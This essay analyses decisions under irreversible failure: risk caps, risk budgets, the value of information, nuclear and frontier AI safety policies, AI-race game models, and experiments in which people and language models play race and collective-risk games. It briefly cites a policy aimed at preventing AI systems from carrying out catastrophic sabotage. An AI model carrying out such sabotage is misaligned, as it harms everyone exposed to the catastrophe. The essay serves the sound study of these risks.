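A cap gives a firm no reason to reduce a risk that is already below the limit. If the cap allows a 4.9% risk of bankruptcy, a firm that follows it strictly would raise its risk from 0.1% to 4.9% for one more pound of profit. The firm can correct this by adding a penalty for failure within the cap, but then it must again assign a value to failure.

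The de minimis principle is to ignore any risk below some threshold, but small risks add up. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that following the principle can mean ignoring a death that is certain, as when someone is sure to die of one of a million causes that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Applying the threshold to the total risk avoids that result, but ordinary people don't have the information to add up all their risks.

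Terje Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, replied that problems arise whether the threshold applies to single risks or to the total. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expected such thresholds to be helpful or harmless in most cases. But he warned that the risk people face can differ greatly from the nominal level, and he wanted regulators to judge the whole portfolio of risks.

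### Repeated decisions and risk budgets

Capping the probability of ruin for each decision does not cap it over many decisions. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin a hundred times stays within a 1% cap each time, but has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of being ruined.

A person can set a lifetime budget for the risk of irreversible failure and divide it among their decisions. For example, limiting the risk of each of a hundred decisions to 0.05% keeps the total at or below 5%. This works even if the risks are connected, because the total chance of failure is never more than the sum of the separate risks.

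Equal shares are inefficient, though, because accepting the same risk brings more benefit at some points than at others. Ono and colleagues designed a planner that divides the allowed risk unequally. In their example, a passenger flies a small automated aircraft from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, past a storm and a no-fly zone. The passenger wants less than a 1% chance of missing a stage of the trip, and at most a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone. The planner can take most of that second risk at the one corner where passing closer to the hazard shortens the route, and keep wide margins elsewhere.

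A risk budget requires the planner to remember past risks. Suppose a person with a lifetime limit of 5% takes a 4% risk and survives. The remaining risk x must satisfy 0.04 + 0.96x ≤ 0.05, so they may take only about 1% more. Someone with the same prospects who has taken no risks may still take 5%. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) handles limits on a whole mission by enlarging the planner's state description, which makes the problem harder to compute.

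Resetting the budget to the full 5% after each survived risk would restore the cap on single decisions, along with its 63% problem. Using half of the remaining budget each year keeps the total within the original 5%, even over an endless future. A fixed penalty removes the need to track past risks, but it doesn't limit the total. A person offered many gambles whose benefits outweigh the penalty will take them all.

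### When information looks harmful

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, noticed that a chance constraint can give free information a negative value. In Blau's example, sample evidence made the decision-maker worse off, and perfect information made them even worse off.

A shop with a stocking problem shows how this can happen. Demand is 10 units with probability 0.96 and 100 units with probability 0.04. Each unit costs 1, and the shop must meet demand with a probability of at least 95% at the lowest cost. Without a forecast, it stocks 10 units, spends 10, and runs out 4% of the time. With a perfect forecast, it knows when demand will be 100. A stock of 10 would then be certain to fall short, so the shop has to buy 100, and its average cost rises to 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 13.6. A forecast that catches half of the surges and never raises a false alarm gives an average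 cost of 11.8. Measured by the reduction in average cost, the imperfect forecast is worth −1.8 and the perfect one −3.6.

With the perfect forecast the shop never runs out, so it isn't really worse off. Its objective counts the cost of the extra stock but not the benefit. The shop also applies the 95% rule separately after each forecast. If the rule covered the whole plan, the shop could ignore the forecast and keep spending 10, so information would never have a negative value. Charging for shortages also prevents negative values. At 1,000 per shortage, the shop's average cost is 50 without a forecast and 13.6 with a perfect one, so the forecast is worth 36.4.

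The dispute over Blau's example lasted more than a decade. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, complained in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* that Blau hinted at wider objections without developing them. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, added a utility function, after which information no longer had negative value. LaValle's *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* objected that this replaces the original problem with a different one and so doesn't resolve Blau's example. LaValle has the stronger argument, since a shop that pays for shortages has different aims from one that only has to keep them rare. The harshest criticism came from *Decision Problems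 Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, which called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

### Does irreversible failure reverse the value of information?

In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (January 2026), Kirk describes people who act on a belief b, the probability that their situation is safe. When b drops below a threshold, they switch to actions that can cause a collapse, as depositors do when they withdraw their money. Kirk concludes that more precise information makes collapse more likely because failure is irreversible, and that people should choose vaguer signals.

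The argument depends on a lemma that the chance of survival is concave in b near the threshold. The value of a concave function at an average belief is at least the average of its values at the beliefs on either side. A signal spreads beliefs around their average, so if the lemma held, signals near the threshold would lower the average chance of survival.

This example tests the lemma with a threshold of 0.5. The probability of survival is 1 above the threshold and 0.5 below it. The signal raises or lowers the belief by 0.1 with equal probability.

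| Belief before the signal | Survival without it | Belief after the signal | Average survival with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 or 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.35 or 0.55 | 0.75 |

The signal does harm just above the threshold, as Kirk expects, but it helps just below the threshold, because good news can stop people from taking the dangerous action. The survival function is therefore not concave around the threshold.

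Kirk's proof avoids the jump by assuming that survival is continuous and only changes slope at the threshold, with the smaller slope on the left. This assumption makes the curve convex, and information raises the average of a convex function. If the smaller slope were on the right, survival would climb to the threshold and then level off, and a vaguer signal would help. The proof therefore depends on the curve being convex, which irreversible failure does not guarantee.

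Kirk also holds behaviour fixed while the information changes, although people usually want information so that they can change what they do. Suppose that holding on is safe in good conditions but has a 40% chance of survival in bad ones, while retreating has an 80% chance in both. If good and bad conditions are equally likely, the best choice without further information is to retreat, which gives an 80% chance of survival. Someone who learns the conditions first can hold on in good ones and retreat in bad ones, which raises the chance of survival to 90%.

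*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) cites David Blackwell's general result that giving a single rational player less accurate information before a decision can't raise the player's best expected utility. The player could always ignore the more accurate information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that this guarantee can fail for people who lack exact probabilities and have to act on whatever they learn. Neither condition holds in Kirk's colonial example, where one ruler chooses both how much to take from a colony and how accurate the reports on unrest should be. The ruler could commission accurate reports and not read them.

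Information can do harm when there are several players, but Kirk's two-player example does not show this. Each player continues or withdraws, and one withdrawal ends the game with nothing for anyone. Continuing yields a positive payoff in good times and 0 in bad times. Kirk claims that no safe equilibrium exists when signals are very precise. But continuing never yields less than withdrawing, so "always continue" is an equilibrium at every level of precision, and under it the game never collapses. In a related calculation, the chance that noise triggers a withdrawal in good times approaches 0 as signals become more precise, but Kirk takes the limit to be 1.

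Information can reduce survival when the person using it is not trying to maximize survival. Suppose a manager who values failure at 0 can take a safe plan, which always survives and is worth 60, or a bold plan, which is worth 100 if it survives. The bold plan survives with probability 0.9 in good times and 0.1 in bad times, which are equally likely. Without a forecast, the bold plan has an expected payoff of 50, so the manager chooses the safe one. With a perfect forecast, the manager takes the bold plan in good times, which raises the expected payoff from 60 to 75 but lowers the probability of survival from 1 to 0.95. Creditors who would bear the loss might prefer the manager not to have the forecast.

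### Limits in nuclear and AI safety

Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents. The commission has also long used benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. It treats these figures as goals for its own decisions, not legal limits on each plant.

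These limits apply to each reactor separately, so the total risk grows with the number of reactors. A reactor exactly at the core-damage benchmark has a 0.4% chance of a core-damage accident in forty years. If 400 reactors all ran at the benchmark for that long, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 80%.

AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies twelve companies with such policies and lists capability thresholds as the first element they share. For instance, a company tests whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it could.

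OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives figures for the size of a harm but not for its acceptable probability. It covers, among other harms, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates probabilities for some of these risks, sorts models into capability tiers, and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it sets by an overall judgement of the evidence. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it.

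The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 likewise sets thresholds without a maximum probability. For AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) says its new Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models, but the policy sets no numerical limit on the total.

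Applying a numerical cap requires an estimate of the probability of failure. Reactor engineers can estimate it from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable record, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. A made-up 1-in-10,000 limit would be no stricter than a demand for a strong argument, though it would show outsiders how much risk a company thinks is tolerable.

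Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to a cap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic no longer promises to do this regardless of what other developers do. It now promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is a comparison of payoffs rather than a cap on risk. Its reason is that the overall risk depends on several developers, so if one paused, the least careful could set the pace.

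## When several parties can cause a shared failure

Someone choosing between options A and B controls the whole risk of failure, but an AI developer or a depositor in a weak bank controls only part of it and has to predict what others will do. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. To find one, they need to know how each player values failure.

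### Games of survival

*On Games of Survival* (Milnor and Shapley, 1956) presents an early model in which each player can fail separately. Two gamblers with limited money replay the same game until one goes broke. The first player's payoff is 0 for going broke, 1 for outlasting the opponent, and Q, a number between 0 and 1, if play continues forever. The second player's payoff is 1 minus the first's.

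The model has to include Q, the value of both players surviving, because the players choose their own bets and so may be able to avoid ruin indefinitely. In a simplified version of one of Milnor and Shapley's examples, the players have five coins each, and in every round the first player either bets one coin at even odds or sits out. Betting until somebody is broke wins half the time, so it is worth 0.5. The first player could instead bet until they have either all ten coins or only one, then sit out forever if they have one left. This plan wins with probability 4/9, so it is worth 4/9 + (5/9)Q, which is more than 0.5 whenever Q is above 0.1. The best strategy therefore depends on Q, even though the values of ruin and victory are fixed.

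Milnor and Shapley proved that the solution does not depend on Q if money changes hands in every round. Without the option to sit out, the example is worth 0.5 for any Q. The worth of money is then the chance of survival it adds, as Milnor and Shapley intended. In this game, each extra coin adds ten percentage points to the chance of outlasting the opponent.

The model can't represent a common interest in survival. If joint survival is worth 0.9 to one player, it is worth only 0.1 to the other. The model also excludes the ruin of both players, which is the main concern in the models that follow.

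### A run on a bank

One depositor's withdrawal can close a bank for everybody. In the bank-run model of *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, Kirk considers a bank with so little cash left that one more withdrawal would exhaust it. A depositor who withdraws receives the deposit, d. A depositor who stays bears a waiting cost, c, then receives d if the bank survives or a smaller liquidation payoff, l, if it fails. If the depositor believes that the bank will fail with probability q, withdrawing is better when

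d > (1 − q)(d − c) + q(l − c).

The right-hand side equals d − c − q(d − l), so the condition reduces to

c + q(d − l) > 0.

This always holds when waiting is costly and d exceeds l. The depositor withdraws even if the bank is certain to survive, because the model includes no reward for staying. Kirk contrasts "weak" depositors, who find waiting costly, with "strong" ones, who prefer that the bank continue. But even a depositor with no waiting cost withdraws at any q above zero and is indifferent when q is zero.

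If the bank pays interest to depositors who stay, each depositor's best choice depends on whether they expect the others to stay or run. Suppose the deposit is 100, waiting costs 1, and a surviving bank pays 5 in interest. If liquidation pays 40, the depositor withdraws when q, the chance they give to the bank failing, is above about 6%. If it pays 90, the threshold rises to about 27%. This is the classic account of bank runs, from Diamond and Dybvig (1983), which Kirk hoped to go beyond.

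Kirk is right that a few people can decide the outcome for everyone. If each of 20 depositors has a 10% chance of being weak, and every weak depositor withdraws, the bank has at least a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, chance of failing. Depositors who withdraw in time bear none of the loss.

The example does not support Kirk's wider argument about missing payoffs, because the model specifies the payoff after failure, l. Kirk also compares ordinary expected payoffs to show that withdrawing is rational. The survival-first rule, which Kirk's axioms were meant to justify, would require the depositor to stay whenever q is below 1, because withdrawing closes the bank for certain.

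### How much worse is disaster than a rival's win?

In a race to build a dangerous technology, the winner's safety precautions determine the risk for everyone. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of such a race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The firm with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows.

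Disaster is worth 0 to every firm, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is called enmity. An enmity of 0.4 means losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster, and an enmity of 1 means the two are equally bad.

Suppose that two firms know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the other firm can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford precautions up to the level at which these are equal:

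s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, the winner's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the other firm's is 0.15. If both had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, and they would have received 1 and 0.6.

The value a firm assigns to disaster affects the result through e. Suppose a firm values its own win at 100 and a rival's at 60. If it values disaster at 0, a rival's win is 40 worse than its own and disaster is 100 worse, so e is 40/100, or 0.4. If it values disaster at −340, e is 40/440, or about 0.09. This is below the lead of 0.1, so the leader takes full precautions. The danger therefore disappears if both firms assign disaster a low enough value.

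More competitors make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 80% with two firms and 90% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the risk can rise when firms know more about their position in the race.

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause, a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. This makes losing less bad and so reduces enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.1, if the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value at 80% of their own profits, enmity falls from 0.4 to about 0.22, safety rises to 0.45, and the expected payoffs rise to about 0.41 and 0.32. Both firms gain from joining even though the winner gives away half the prize. But they must trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge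 that a firm with such a technology might be powerful enough to refuse.

### When shared ruin cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making disaster worse may not slow a race at all. Two players can deploy a technology that is safe with probability π. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gains a prize V if the technology is safe. If it isn't, both players lose D. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

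πV − (1 − π)D − I for the first player and −(1 − π)D for the second.

The term for ruin is the same whether a player is first or second, so a player who must be one or the other can ignore it. The value of failure cancels in the same way when someone chooses between two options that are equally likely to fail.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and V is 50.

| Cost of ruin to each player | Deploying first | Deploying second | Nobody deploys |
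|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −370 | −400 | 0 |

Going first is better than going second by 30 in both rows. This pattern occurs in a range of prizes that Tan calls the suicide region, where players race even though deployment has a negative expected payoff. When the loss from ruin is 200, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Going first beats going second above the lower end, and deployment has a positive expected payoff above the upper end. When the loss is 2,000, the upper end rises to 512.5. Tan's proposition subtracts the two ends in the wrong order, but the region does widen. With a loss of 200, a planner who counted both players' losses would not deploy until the prize reached 112.5.

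Tan gives too little weight to the last column of the table. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than the −10 from going first, so holding back is the best reply to a rival who also holds back. Ruin cancels out of the comparison only because Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but with these payoffs a pause would hold as long as each player trusted the other to keep to it.

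The size of the loss from ruin also matters again when the players differ in safety. If a player thinks that its own technology is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the advantage of going first rises from 30 to 50 when the loss is 200, and to 230 when it is 2,000. A worse disaster makes this player more eager to deploy, and Tan calls the extra incentive the saviour premium. The effect is reversed for a player who thinks that its rival is safer. If the rival's probability is 0.9 and the loss is 2,000, going second is better by 170.

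Tan proposes two remedies, which change the payoffs for going first and second. One is a liability that only the first player bears. It must be twice the loss from ruin to match the planner's threshold, and Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral on that scale against a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize. In the example where the loss from ruin is 200, guaranteeing the second player 44% of the prize would be enough.

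### When rivals can see each other stop

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when such firms could slow down without an enforceable agreement. In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and drops to zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever, so each earns zero from then on, which is less than any surviving firm can earn.

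A firm that expects its rival to stop now should continue for as long as

growth rate of its profit from further progress > hazard rate.

A little more progress raises the value of the business at the growth rate and risks all of that value at the hazard rate. The size of the business cancels out because failure is worth zero. More generally, if V is the value of a firm that has stopped and F is the value of failure, further progress is worthwhile only if the growth rate exceeds the hazard rate multiplied by (V − F)/V. A firm that would also face liabilities as large as its business has F = −V, so it should stop at half the hazard rate at which it would stop if failure were worth zero.

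Suppose that a year of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% and a year of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year, with all rates compounded continuously. The firms stop when the hazard rate reaches 50%, after 2.3 years, with about a 53% chance of disaster. If they could agree on a common stopping date, they would take into account the harm each does to the other, which reduces the net rate of profit growth from joint progress to 25%. They would then stop after about 0.56 years, with a 12% chance of disaster. They would choose the same date without an agreement if each faced liabilities equal to the value of its business.

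Competition makes the firms go too far, but they stop before ruin is certain. At 2.3 years, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. For a wide class of profit functions, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm stops no earlier than a monopolist would and goes no further than a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop.

This result depends on each firm being able to see its rival stop. In another example, the hazard is constant and so high that both firms would be better off if they both stopped immediately. Stopping together is worth 10 times current yearly profit to each firm, and racing forever about 1.2 times. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, because a firm that stopped alone would lose ground while still exposed to the danger. The expected time to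 disaster is one year, so monitoring would have to be extremely poor for slow detection alone to sustain a race.

A lack of trust is more damaging. Suppose news takes two years on average and each firm suspects the other might be a type that never stops. With the same numbers, every equilibrium is a race to ruin if a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, there is also an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. Above 17%, rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust rises.

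Faster news about whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. It reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but also what it loses by racing until the rival has proved that it stopped. If each firm thinks there is a 9.1% chance that its rival is rational, cutting the average delay in news from 2 years to 1.8 eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.7 years.

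### Pacing the frontier

In *Racing to Ruin*, a technology stops being dangerous when firms stop advancing it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, even during a pause. Firms can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Disaster again ends both firms' profits and does them no other harm.

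The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, staying level with safety research and facing no risk. The growth rate of profit is α for a firm's own progress, minus β for its rival's. The main result compares the hazard rate with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

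The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. The upper one is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down alone. (When the hazard varies with the distance from safety, a suitable average takes its place. The result covers strategies that depend only on the current position, not on the history of play.)

When α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The time unit is arbitrary. The table gives each firm's expected payoff as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time.

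| Hazard rate when ahead of safety | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race. In the top row, racing is better for the firms because they lose only their future profits in a disaster. Pacing would have the higher payoff if a disaster also cost each firm more than about 0.27 times its profit per unit of time at that date, so the break-even failure value is only slightly below zero. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider social losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

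Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's new models produce profit and risk, and become visible to its rival, only after a delay. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing remains an equilibrium only if the delay is less than about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average time to disaster in a race. With a longer delay, a firm can build too large a lead before its rival responds.

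Tan reaches a different conclusion about deterrence from Fudenberg and Koh, mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan's players expect the other side to deploy whatever they do, so the prospect of a greater disaster does not deter them. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back, and a higher risk makes restraint more attractive. Which assumption fits a real race depends on whether the competitors can observe and respond to each other's decisions.

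### People in an idealised AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies competing in an online race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and earned 1 unit, or 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps and earned 2.4 units, or 2 if the other player also chose Unsafe. Once five rounds had been played, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

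Failure in this experiment affected only the player who failed. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. A player who finished behind faced no risk of a setback. These rules imply the following average payoffs for players who never change their choice.

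| Cap on the risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Among these fixed plans, staying safe is the best reply to a safe opponent at the two higher caps. But a player can do much better by choosing Unsafe just once, which is enough to win the race against someone who always plays safe. This averages about 97 units even at the 90% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

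In unplanned analyses of 338 participants, people responded to their opponents. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute this to a fear of falling behind, but the payment rule could also explain it. Setbacks affect only those who win or tie, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk. At the 90% cap, a player whose opponent always chooses Unsafe would average 16.6 units by choosing Safe once, falling behind, and then choosing Unsafe every time, compared with 6.8 by staying level.

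The experiment therefore provides little evidence about shared disasters, because it tests how people behave when only the winner may lose the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han list this focus on private risk among its limitations.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against copies of itself and under the same rules for setbacks. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17% of the time), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%). The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time.

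Humans and GPT-5-nano had similar averages but played differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, human players appeared in all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Human play also differed from the predictions of a model in which strategies with high payoffs spread. At its standard setting, the model predicted 98% unsafe play at the 60% cap and 2% at the 90% cap, but human behaviour barely changed between the two.

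It is unclear how well language models understand such a game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. More capable models may do much better, so it makes sense to test each model's understanding before interpreting its choices.

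Instructions can also change how a model treats the risk. In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues described the executive running each company with a sentence based on a scale of attitudes to gambling. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose Unsafe in 6% of its decisions with descriptions from one end of the scale and in 63% with descriptions from the other.

### A disaster that the whole group shares

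*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which failure is shared. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40(1 − p). Meeting the target is therefore better for the group when p is above one half. Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk, since one player can't reach the target alone.

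The threshold of one half depends on valuing catastrophe at zero, the same as ending with no money. If catastrophe were worth −40 to each player, the expected payoff from contributing nothing would be 40 − 80p, and meeting the target would be better whenever p was above one quarter.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models, each from a different provider, in 3,950 games. Four of them contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. At a 10% risk, contributing this share leaves a player with 20 units instead of an expected 36. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. In earlier experiments, human groups reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

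The basic instructions called the loss a disaster and said that the group must reach the target. They did not give the player a goal, so they left open how much the model should value avoiding the loss. When new instructions said that only the player's own final cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only one of the five, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. Several models could correctly identify the plan with the higher expected payoff, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

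The models also adjusted poorly to other players. When five scripted partners played in a way that made any contribution useless, none of the models stopped contributing altogether. In groups that mixed two models, a group exactly on course to reach its target often missed it because one player stopped contributing in the last round.

Within a group, a player who contributes less than another has a higher expected payoff, unless catastrophe is certain and leaves everyone with nothing. All six players face the same chance of catastrophe, so it doesn't favour any of them, just as the chance of ruin doesn't favour either Tan's first or second player. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents who copied whoever earned more, the model that contributed least took over and the group failed more often. In a population of 30, agents formed many different groups and could also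 earn more by belonging to one that avoided catastrophe. In that population, the model that contributed exactly its equal share did best at moderate and high risk.

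## Choosing when to develop a risky technology

In a race, no single developer controls the whole risk. Suppose instead that one planner decides when everyone gets a technology that could make life much better or kill everyone. The planner can develop it now, or first spend ten years making it safer.

### Develop now or wait ten years

Developing now carries a 10% chance of human extinction. Ten years of safety research would cut that to 4%, but in each of those years humanity also faces a 0.2% risk of extinction from other causes, which the finished technology would remove. All these numbers are illustrative. Humanity survives with probability 0.90 if the planner develops now, and with probability

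0.96 × 0.998^10 ≈ 0.941

if the planner waits.

Waiting raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 94.1%, but it delays the benefits by ten years. Let d be the fraction of the value of surviving that the delay removes. If extinction has a value of 0, waiting has the higher expected payoff when 0.941 × (1 − d) > 0.90, which requires d to be below about 4.4%.

For people with forty years left to live, 4.4% is about 1.7 years of life. If humanity would otherwise last a million years and every year counts equally, the same 4.4% is more than 43,000 years, and a ten-year delay hardly matters by comparison.

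People go on living as they do now during the delay, so they lose ten years of improvement, not ten years of life. If the technology makes each year better by a fraction b, someone with forty years left loses 10b out of 40(1 + b), which is less than 4.4% when b is below about 21%. The limit on b rises to about 27% if the planner also counts the ordinary years that people enjoy before a failed launch, which are payoffs before failure, like the profits of firms that later closed.

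Now suppose that waiting reduces the value of survival to the people alive today by 10%, from 100 to 90. The expected payoff is 90 + 0.10F if the planner develops now and 84.7 + 0.059F if the planner waits, where F is the failure value.

| Treatment of extinction | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Valued at 0 | Develop now | A delay that costs less than 4.4% |
| Valued at −2,500 | Wait | A failure value above −130 |
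| Valued at minus infinity | Tie | An option with no risk |
| Survival first | Wait | A background risk above 0.64% a year |
| 8% cap | Wait | A cap of 10% or more, which allows both |
| 5% cap | Neither | A cap of at least 5.9% |

The break-even failure value is −130. The payoffs count only people alive today, so waiting is better if extinction would also destroy more than 130 units of value in the lives of later generations. In the earlier estimate of the loss from extinction, with a critical level of 0, later generations had 25 times as many good years ahead of them as the people then alive. That corresponds to a failure value of −2,500, far below break-even.

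If extinction is valued at 0, developing now is still the better choice even if ten years of research would remove the launch risk entirely, because waiting would then be worth only 0.980 × 90 = 88.2. Waiting becomes the better choice if the risk of developing now is above about 15%. A survival-first planner ignores the value lost by delaying, and waits unless the background risk is above 0.64% a year or research leaves a launch risk above about 8.2%.

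The background risk matters only because the technology is supposed to remove it. If the technology didn't, humanity would face the same background risk under both plans, and the risk would cancel out. Waiting would then be better whenever the delay reduced the value of survival by less than 6.25%, if extinction is valued at 0.

The planner could also ban the technology. A ban gives the best chance of surviving the next thirty years, but after that the accumulated background risk exceeds the 5.9% risk of waiting and then developing. A planner who puts survival first would therefore choose the ban when looking twenty years ahead, but not when looking fifty years ahead.

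Ten years isn't necessarily the best delay. If the launch risk falls from 10% to 4% in ten years, it falls by about 8.8% a year. If that pace continued, survival would be most likely with a delay of about 17 years, when the launch risk would be 2.1%. After that, another year of research would lower the launch risk by less than the background risk it added. Waiting 17 years instead of ten raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point, to 94.6%. If each year of delay reduces the value of surviving by more than about 0.8%, a planner who values extinction at 0 should develop immediately.

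In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) studied this kind of trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, because they may die of something else while they wait.

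### Growth against extinction

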